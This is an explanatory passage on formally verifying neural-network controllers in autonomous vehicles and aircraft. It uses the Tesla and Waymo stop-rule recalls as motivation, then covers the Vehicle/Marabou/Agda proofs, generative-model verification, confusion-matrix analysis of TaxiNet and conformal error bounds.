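Two American recalls show cars breaking rules of this kind for different reasons. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because of a function called "rolling stop". According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping completely. It worked only if seven conditions were met, including that the car's software had not detected any relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

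The developers had specified the wrong behaviour, so a better sign detector would not have prevented this. The function only worked at junctions that the software had identified as all-way stops. A car that brakes to 5.6 mph while the sign is in view and then rolls on can also satisfy the single-image rule, but it clearly violates the temporal formula, because 5.6 mph is 2.5 m/s, 25 times the limit for standing still. Tesla disabled the function with a software update. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 cars with the company's "Full Self-Driving Beta" software, and failing to stop completely was again among the faults.

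Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble with the second half of a different duty. In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. Temporal logic has an operator for this, "until" ($\mathbf{U}$):

$$\text{standing still}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{signals off}$$

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved the car out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions, and finished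 installing a correction on 17 November 2025.

A rule about single images comes close to the legal duty for a school bus, though not for a stop sign, because the duty lasts exactly as long as the bus's signals are active. A property such as "if the detector reports a bus with active signals, the car does not accelerate" would have forbidden the behaviour that led to the recall. If the system being checked had included both this property and the rule about priority vehicles, a solver could in principle have found a conflict between them.

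The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the correction. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. In effect, the worker served as the detector and missed the signals. The rule "if yes, stay" would not have prevented this, because it holds vacuously when the answer is no.

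The matter is unresolved. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

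### From one step to a whole drive

A solver for neural networks checks what the controller does at one moment. Adding a timer to that check would let the car leave after its wait, but would not ensure that it stops at the line. Suppose the controller also receives the number of seconds since the car stopped, and the property requires it to brake at 3 m/s² or harder whenever the detector outputs yes and the car has not yet stood still for 3 seconds. A car that first detects the sign from 100 m away at 50 km/h would stop 68 m short of the line, wait there, and might then drive through the junction without slowing down.

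The property has to include the distance to the line. Suppose the car knows its speed $v$ and its distance $d$ from the line exactly, and consider the condition

$$v^2 \le 6d$$

The condition $v^2 \le 6d$ means that the car can still stop before the line by braking at 3 m/s². The controller must brake at this rate or harder as soon as $v^2$ reaches $6d$, which happens at 32 m for a car travelling at 50 km/h. Over each metre of such braking, $v^2$ falls by at least 6 and $6d$ falls by exactly 6, so the condition continues to hold. At the line, $d$ is 0, so $v$ must be 0 too.

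A condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant. It turns a fact about single decisions into a fact about the whole approach. (A real controller decides at intervals. With ten decisions a second, the car travels 1.4 m between two of them at 50 km/h, so it would have to start braking a little earlier.)

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, give a complete proof of this kind for a neural controller. Vehicle is a language for writing properties of networks so that several verification tools can use them. In their example, wind pushes a car sideways on a straight road 6 m wide. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of up to 0.25 m. At each step, a small network receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, both measured from the middle of the road, and returns a change $c(x,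 y)$ in the car's sideways speed. They prove that if the wind never changes by more than 1 unit per step, the car never leaves the road.

The proof requires the controller to satisfy one property:

$$|x| \le 3.25\ \wedge\ |y| \le 3.25\ \Rightarrow\ |c(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

The expression $2x - y$ forecasts where the car will be after the next step without a correction. If the last reading $y$ was 0.5 m and the current reading $x$ is 1 m, the car has moved 0.5 m to one side and the forecast is about 1.5 m. The controller's correction has to bring this forecast within 1.25 m of zero, so any correction between −2.75 and −0.25 is allowed. A perfect controller would return $y - 2x$, and the 1.25 m leaves room for the network's errors.

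The number 1.25 is what remains of the road after the other errors. Without a correction or a change in the wind, the car moves as far in the next step as in the last one. Its next position is therefore

$$p_{\text{next}} = 2p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{before}} + c(x, y) + \text{change in wind}$$

Replacing the two positions with readings adds an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m. The change in the wind adds at most 1 m. The distance from the middle is then less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m, which is half the width of the road.

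Since the car is less than 3 m from the middle, its next reading is less than 3.25 m from the middle. The controller's property therefore applies at the next step and, by induction, at every step after that. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no wind, this argument covers drives of any length, although the solver has checked only a single decision.

### Three tools and the gap between them

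The proof has three levels, and no single tool handles all of them:

| Level | Property | How it is established |
|---|---|---|
| The car | It never leaves the road | Induction in Agda |
| The controller, in metres | The forecast is cancelled to within 1.25 m | Translation by Vehicle |
| The network, in rescaled numbers | Two formulas have no solution | Search by Marabou |

Agda is an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person. It is well suited to the induction but not to verifying the network. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network that anyone has verified in such a prover alone has a few hundred neurons. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues extended, can search through the network's ReLU cases, but it can't carry out an induction about a car.

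Nor do the two tools describe the controller in the same numbers. Networks learn best from inputs of a standard size, so the program rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 m to the range 0 to 1:

$$x_0 = \frac{x + 4}{8}$$

A reading of 3.25 m becomes 0.90625, and −3.25 m becomes 0.09375. The published version by Daggitt and colleagues prints the two formulas that Marabou receives. One asks for rescaled readings $x_0$ and $x_1$, both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output $y_0$ with

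$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$$

This formula is the condition for violating the lower limit, $c(x, y) + 2x - y \le -1.25$, with $x = 8x_0 - 4$ and $y = 8x_1 - 4$ substituted in. The other formula covers the upper limit in the same way. If neither has a solution, the controller's property holds.

Few readers would recognise the number 2.75 as a rule about staying on the road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about quantities in units such as metres with proofs about a network's raw inputs. Solvers are not built to handle arbitrary conversions between these quantities and the inputs. A person could write the converted property into the theorem prover by hand, but for a network with tens of thousands of inputs it would be enormous and unreadable.

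Without a tool like Vehicle, engineers usually write the property three times, for training, for the solver and for the theorem prover, and judge informally whether the versions agree. If one version were written for readings from −5 to 5 m, each tool could accept its own version and the car could still leave the road. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the property once, in metres, with the rescaling. The compiler produces the formulas for Marabou and the statement for Agda. It also produces a loss function, which penalises violations during training but can't guarantee that the trained network has none. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

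Agda treats the controller as an unknown function and queries Vehicle to check whether the property has been proved. Vehicle stores the result with a hash, a short code computed from the network file. If a developer retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

The Agda proof therefore depends on both Vehicle and Marabou being correct. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle's translations for training and for the solver preserve the meaning of a property, but they haven't proved this for the export to Agda. Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as exact, and it rejects properties that Marabou can't handle, such as those with non-linear constraints. The stopping condition $v^2 \le 6d$ is non-linear, so the engineer would have to replace it with a stricter linear one, for instance a maximum speed for each ten-metre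 stretch before the line.

### Why a camera is harder than a position sensor

The crosswind proof links the network's input to the road through its only assumption about the sensor, that each reading is within 0.25 m of the true position. Two such readings are enough to forecast the next position. The controller's property covers every pair of readings within 3.25 m of the middle of the road, whether or not the pair ever occurs.

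A camera records brightness values, none of which is a distance plus a small error. The same position produces different images at noon and at dusk, or with a lorry in the next lane. To repeat the proof with a camera, someone would have to specify which images can occur at each position. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method is "not currently easily applicable" to computer vision because it needs a precise specification. They also call their car a toy example, since a real car has more complicated dynamics and other tasks, such as avoiding obstacles.

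A specification network provides only part of a proof that the car stops at the line, because its output "yes" does not appear in the equations of motion. Suppose a solver has proved that the controller brakes at 3 m/s² whenever $g$ outputs yes. To infer where the car stops, the engineer also needs a premise such as "$g$ outputs yes on every image that the camera takes between 40 m and 5 m before the line". That premise depends on signs, weather and optics as well as the network, and neither Marabou nor Agda can prove it without a model of all of them.

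### Verifying what agents can bring about

A person who understands the problem has to supply the invariant. An older approach needs no invariant because it checks a limited number of steps in full. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues applied this approach in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* to agents that perceive their surroundings with neural networks and choose their actions by ordinary programmed rules. In the crosswind car, by contrast, the network is the controller.

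Their properties concern what an agent is able to achieve when other agents also make choices. The formula

$$\langle\langle \text{own} \rangle\rangle\, \mathbf{X}^k\ \text{safe}$$

means that the agent "own" has a way of acting that makes the situation safe after $k$ steps, whatever the others do. For two steps, it must have a first action such that, for every response, it has a second action that leads to safety for every further response. A companion operator expresses that an agent can't prevent an outcome, and the language can also state that something holds until a goal is reached within $k$ steps.

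The problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps. The limit turns it into an integer program like the one described earlier, with on-or-off variables for the ReLUs. The program contains a copy of the networks and the equations of motion for each step. If the property requires a choice for the agent, more on-or-off variables select one of its actions. If it requires safety against every response, the program includes a separate copy of the future steps for each response. Akintunde and colleagues show how to encode the problem as either one large program or many smaller ones that can run in parallel.

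The test case is two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each has a collision-avoidance system that issues a new instruction every second, and each pilot chooses an acceleration that the instruction permits. Each system consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction. Each network has four inputs, nine outputs and seven hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, or 315 hidden ReLUs in total. The aircraft are considered safe when their heights differ by more than 100 feet. They start closer than that, with one descending and the other climbing. In one starting position, the descending aircraft is about 30 feet above the other. If both kept their vertical speeds of 5 feet per second, they would be at the same height after three seconds.

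Akintunde and colleagues allowed each pilot two choices per second. The four combinations lead to 16 possible courses of events after two seconds and more than a million after ten. They showed that the problem is at least as hard as deciding logical formulas in which "there is" and "for all" alternate, which computer scientists believe is harder than 3-SAT. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that consist entirely of ReLU networks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers systems with any number of neural-symbolic agents.

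A stop at a sign would need many steps even without other traffic. Braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds, and the wait adds another 3. With ten decisions per second, the program would contain 76 copies of the controller, whereas the induction for the crosswind car needed only one.

The copies would also need images. Although the networks in the aircraft serve as perception, their four inputs are the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft meet. A short equation gives the next second's values from the current ones and the pilots' choices, but no comparable equation gives the next camera image from the current one and the braking force.

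## Verifying the whole driving loop when the camera cannot be modelled exactly

For very simple scenes, an equation can turn a position into an image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) verifies controllers that receive drawn images of standard control problems, such as two linked rods swinging from a pivot. In the drawing, each rod turns by exactly its angle in the simulation, and the second rod also moves with the end of the first. If, for example, the first angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second is between 10 and 13, these rules give a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. Passing these limits through the controller and the equations of motion gives a set that contains every possible next position of the rods.

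Reachability analysis repeats this at each time step, producing a set that contains every state the system could be in at that step. A state is a list of quantities such as position and speed. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps analysed.

Nobody has exact rules for how a street, with its shadows, puddles and lorries, will appear in a camera image. Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with something simpler: a network that generates images, a table of how often the perception network misreads images, or limits on the size of its errors. Any of these makes the rest of the loop computable, but the proof then depends on how well the substitute matches the real camera.

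### Generated pictures of a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that guides a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the right wing. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and its heading error $\theta$, the angle between its nose and the runway, in degrees. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

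$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

An aircraft 5 m off the centre line and pointing straight ahead therefore steers back by 3.7 degrees, which at this speed turns it by about 3.7 degrees per second.

The generators described earlier restricted checks on single images. Katz and colleagues gave theirs the aircraft's position and heading as inputs, so that it produces pictures for each state. They trained it on 10,000 flight simulator pictures, all from the same 200 m of runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two latent variables account for differences between pictures from the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Verifiers work best with plain ReLU networks, so they first trained a more elaborate generator and then trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it.

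The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture from that cell could cause. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They marked the cells off the runway, then repeatedly marked any cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell provably stays on the runway.

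The runway extends 10 m to each side of the centre line. The unmarked cells cover this whole width if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, and there it probably can't turn in time. A second calculation went forwards in time from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of possible states had shrunk to a small region near the centre line and no longer changed, so the aircraft stays there.

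All of this holds for pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how well those pictures cover the simulator's pictures by measuring recall, the share of training pictures that have a match from the generator within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. The verifier finds the closest match for each training picture by searching the generator's whole range. Measuring recall revealed a flaw in another simplified generator, which produced only pictures taken between two dashes of the centre line, so a proof with it would have covered a runway without dashes.

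For the generator they used, even the worst match differed from the original mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. Even so, the proof does not cover the original picture. The recall test also used the training pictures, so it can't show what happens at dusk or on another runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also removed the outer part of the latent range, from 0.8 to 1 in either direction, because it often produced pictures with visible defects. This excludes 36% of the generator's random draws, although it hardly changed the recall. Estornell and colleagues prefer drawing rules because sets computed with a learned generator may not contain everything the real system can do.

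### A table of misreadings

Boeing's experimental system for guiding aircraft along taxiways uses a network called TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treated the camera and network as a single unit that misreads the aircraft's state with certain probabilities, so they did not try to verify the network or model the camera.

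To estimate the probabilities, they divided the states into five positions and three headings, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known answers, and counted how often it read each true state as each other one. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. For headings, it gives:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
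| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet put 70% of headings and 62% of positions in the right class. The table's size depends only on the number of classes, so the method works for networks of any size.

The aircraft model is equally coarse. At each step the aircraft turns left, turns right or goes straight. If it already points to one side, turning further that way counts as a failure because its heading would exceed the 35-degree limit. The aircraft also fails if it ends up more than 8 m from the centre line, which is off the taxiway.

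The published tables are small enough to work out the first two decisions by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. Multiplying the probabilities for each combination of readings gives 61% for going straight, 27% for a needless right turn and 12% for a needless left turn. After the right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right. The probability that TaxiNet then misreads the state in a way that causes another right turn is 3.7%. The probability of failure within two decisions is therefore about

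$$0.27 \cdot 0.037 \approx 1\%$$

A needless left turn adds almost nothing to this, because TaxiNet is good at recognising that the aircraft points left.

For longer runs, Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which adds up such probabilities over all possible sequences of events. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps.

They also tested a safeguard that discards a picture and takes another when TaxiNet's last layers show a pattern that tends to accompany large errors. About 82% of the pictures passed this check, and TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 76% of those. In the two-decision example, the safeguard lowers the probability of failure from 0.98% to 0.43%. If ten pictures in a row fail the check, the system stops. This almost never happens in the model, because each new picture has the same 82% chance of passing. On a real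 taxiway, if low sun made one picture fail, another taken a moment later would probably fail as well.

The whole analysis assumes that the model can draw a new error from the table at every step, regardless of what happened at the step before. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the conditions stay the same and that the 11,108 pictures represent them.

The probabilities in the table are estimates. TaxiNet never read a left heading as a right one in 2,101 pictures, so the table lists the probability of that error as zero. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for the miss rate, we can only say with 95% confidence that it is below about 0.14%. The researchers used another tool to compute confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but it could not go beyond four steps within two hours, even after they removed the transitions that never occurred in the data.

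### Separate tables for light and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and found that the single table had averaged two very different situations. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. In dark pictures taken when the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, it estimated that the aircraft was pointing left more often (621 pictures) than it gave the correct answer (499).

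Watson and colleagues therefore give each condition its own table. A scenario is a condition together with a number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, they compute two things once: the probability of failure from each starting state, and the probability of ending in each of the other states. Longer runs follow by matrix multiplication. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ list the failure probabilities of two scenarios, and $A_1$ contains the probabilities of getting through the first one to each state, the failure probabilities for the two in a row are

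$$b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. For runs of 40 steps, the results were:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

These are worst cases over all starts in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. The single table makes the system look ten times as dangerous as it is in bright light, and far safer than it is in the dark. An operator who had only that table would not learn that the system might be usable by day.

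The order of conditions is often unknown in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting probabilities that every scenario preserves, much like the invariant for a braking car. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, a run of $k$ scenarios in any order fails with a probability of at most

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k$$

With $\epsilon$ = 1% and ten scenarios, the limit is 9.6%. The rule covers every mixture of the listed scenarios, but it does not cover fog unless someone has made a table for it.

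*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the uncertain entries and the unlisted conditions. It replaces each entry with a confidence interval. If a network reads 2,010 of 2,101 pictures correctly, the 95% interval for that entry runs from about 0.947 to 0.965. With 20 correct out of 21, it runs from 0.76 to 0.999. The model checker then assumes the worst values within the intervals. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, with high confidence in the data.

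When the system moves to a new environment, the engineer collects new pictures there and computes the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If this probability is high, the old proof still applies. Wider intervals raise the probability but weaken the safety result. Peper and colleagues report the median probability over all states, because states with few pictures would otherwise dominate. The median can be high even if the check fails in nearly half of the states, and for a stop sign these could include the last metres before the line.

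### Error bounds for each part of the track

A table needs a small number of classes, so a turn of 5 degrees may fall in the same class as one of 15. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) keep positions and speeds as exact numbers. They write the perception network's reading as the true value plus an error, and look for a limit that the error rarely exceeds.

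Conformal prediction provides such limits from data the network was not trained on. Take $N$ held-out errors and sort them from smallest to largest. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall into any of the $N + 1$ places between, below and above them. To find a limit that the new error exceeds with a probability of at most $\alpha$, one takes the held-out error at position

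$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 errors and $\alpha$ = 5%, this is position 19, the largest error. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it does not matter if a few errors are enormous.

Errors within one drive are related because the same glare can affect many pictures in a row. Waite and colleagues therefore use only the largest error from each drive, and the resulting limit holds for a whole drive.

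A single error limit for the whole track has to be large enough for the worst part, even where errors are smaller. The researchers instead divide the track into regions, record each drive's largest error in each region, and compute a separate limit for each. With seven regions and a total risk of 5%, each region gets a risk of 5%/7 ≈ 0.7%. The probability that an error exceeds the limit in at least one region is then at most the sum of the seven risks, which is 5%. Each regional limit therefore has to hold with higher probability than a single limit would. With 1,500 drives, a risk of 5% would set the limit at the 1,426th smallest error, whereas 0.7% sets it at the 1,491st, which leaves only nine larger ones.

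Reachability analysis then assumes that the error limits always hold. For each region the car could be in, it considers every reading the controller could receive within that region's limit of the true value. The resulting sets contain the whole drive unless an error exceeds its limit, so they contain it with a probability of at least 95%.

Waite and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to roll up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel picture, and a second, very small network chooses the thrust. This second network also receives the car's true speed, because a single picture doesn't show it. The researchers blurred the pictures in a way that was absent from the perception network's training data, which made its errors much larger in some places than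 in others. They simulated 4,000 drives and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them.

The track is 1.8 units long. A smaller set locates the car more precisely:

| Error limits | Largest set of possible positions | Share of the track |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 52% |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 13% |
| One for each of three regions | 0.203 | 11% |
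| One for each of seven regions | 0.115 | 6% |

With a single limit, the analysis cannot even determine which half of the track the car is on when uncertainty is greatest. The position of the boundaries also matters. Five regions of equal length gave 0.520, while four gave 0.230. The researchers placed the boundaries with a search algorithm that favoured low errors early in the drive, because early uncertainty grows with every later step.

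The comparison with the older method, which sets limits for each time step, depends on how well that method is tuned. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025), a longer study, used more drives to tune the older method and reduced its largest set from 0.225 to 0.177. Using seven regions still gave a better result, about 0.115, but took 256 hours of computing instead of 48. When a set overlaps two regions, the analysis must follow two branches, and these branch again at later steps.

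The study also covers a one-tenth-scale model race car that turns a corner in a corridor, using a laser scanner instead of a camera to measure distances. Its perception errors are concentrated near the corner, so the researchers divided the floor into up to nine regions and used the search to distribute the total risk of 5% unevenly among them. With 95% confidence, the car stays about 21 cm from the walls throughout the 50-step, five-second simulation, only slightly more than the 20 cm obtained with limits for each time step.

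Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging similar sets into a larger one that contains them. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the guaranteed distance to 21 cm. Raising it to 500 tripled the time without increasing the distance.

### Approaching a stop sign

The methods differ in what a successful analysis establishes:

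| Stand-in | Systems | Result | Conditions covered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures (Katz and colleagues) | Aircraft on a simulated runway | The aircraft never leaves the runway | Every picture the generator can produce | None stated; recall shows how close the pictures are to the training set |
| Error tables (Păsăreanu and colleagues, Watson and colleagues) | Aircraft on a taxiway, simulated race car | A probability of failure | The conditions that have a table | Intervals for short runs only |
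| Error limits by region (Waite and colleagues, Geng and colleagues) | Mountain Car, simulated race car | The states the car can be in at each step | Drives like the held-out ones, with the same controller | 95% for a whole drive |

None of these systems involves a road sign or other traffic. For an approach to a stop sign, a generator would have to take the distance to the stop line as input and draw the sign at the right size. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition comes close to this by drawing a vehicle at a given distance. Two latent variables were enough for 200 m of runway in constant light, but a street would need more to cover dirt, branches, weather and other cars. Each added variable enlarges the space the verifier has to search. The recall test would also need photographs of damaged and half-hidden signs, kept out of the training data, to be informative.

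An error table could list how often the detector reports the sign at 60, 40 and 20 m. Here, drawing a new error at each step could be disastrous. Suppose the detector misses 5% of sign images and takes ten pictures during the approach. If the misses are independent, the probability that all ten fail is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

When misses persist through a whole approach, as they do with graffiti, it is close to 5%. Watson and colleagues would remedy this by treating signs with graffiti as a separate scenario with its own table.

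Error limits for whole drives include such repeated errors automatically. They require a perception network that estimates the distance to the line, not just whether there is a sign. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 m to stop. It starts to brake when the estimated distance falls to 18 m. If estimates can be wrong by 3 m, braking may start only 15 m before the line, and the car may overshoot by 1.7 m. Now suppose the error can reach 3 m when the car is more than 30 m from the line, but is at most 1 m when it is closer. Braking then starts between 19 and 17 m from the line, and the car stops between 2.3 and 0.3 m before it. A single limit of 3 m for all distances could not prove that the car stops before the line. But the temporal rule described earlier counts a stop only within 1 m of the line, and guaranteeing that would require an error below half a metre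 close to the line.

If the network misses a sign altogether, it gives no estimate, so the error is effectively infinite. If this happens in clearly more than 5% of the held-out approaches, the limit is also infinite and the analysis proves nothing. If it happens in fewer, the proof can succeed, but the approaches with missed signs are among the 5% it doesn't cover.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% with two regions would take at least 1,999 held-out approaches. This is fewer than the 3,000 images in the earlier example of a 0.1% miss rate, because the conformal guarantee is an average over possible samples, while that test also required 95% confidence in the sample at hand. With exactly 1,999 approaches, the limit for each region is the largest error among them, so a single missed sign would make the limit infinite.
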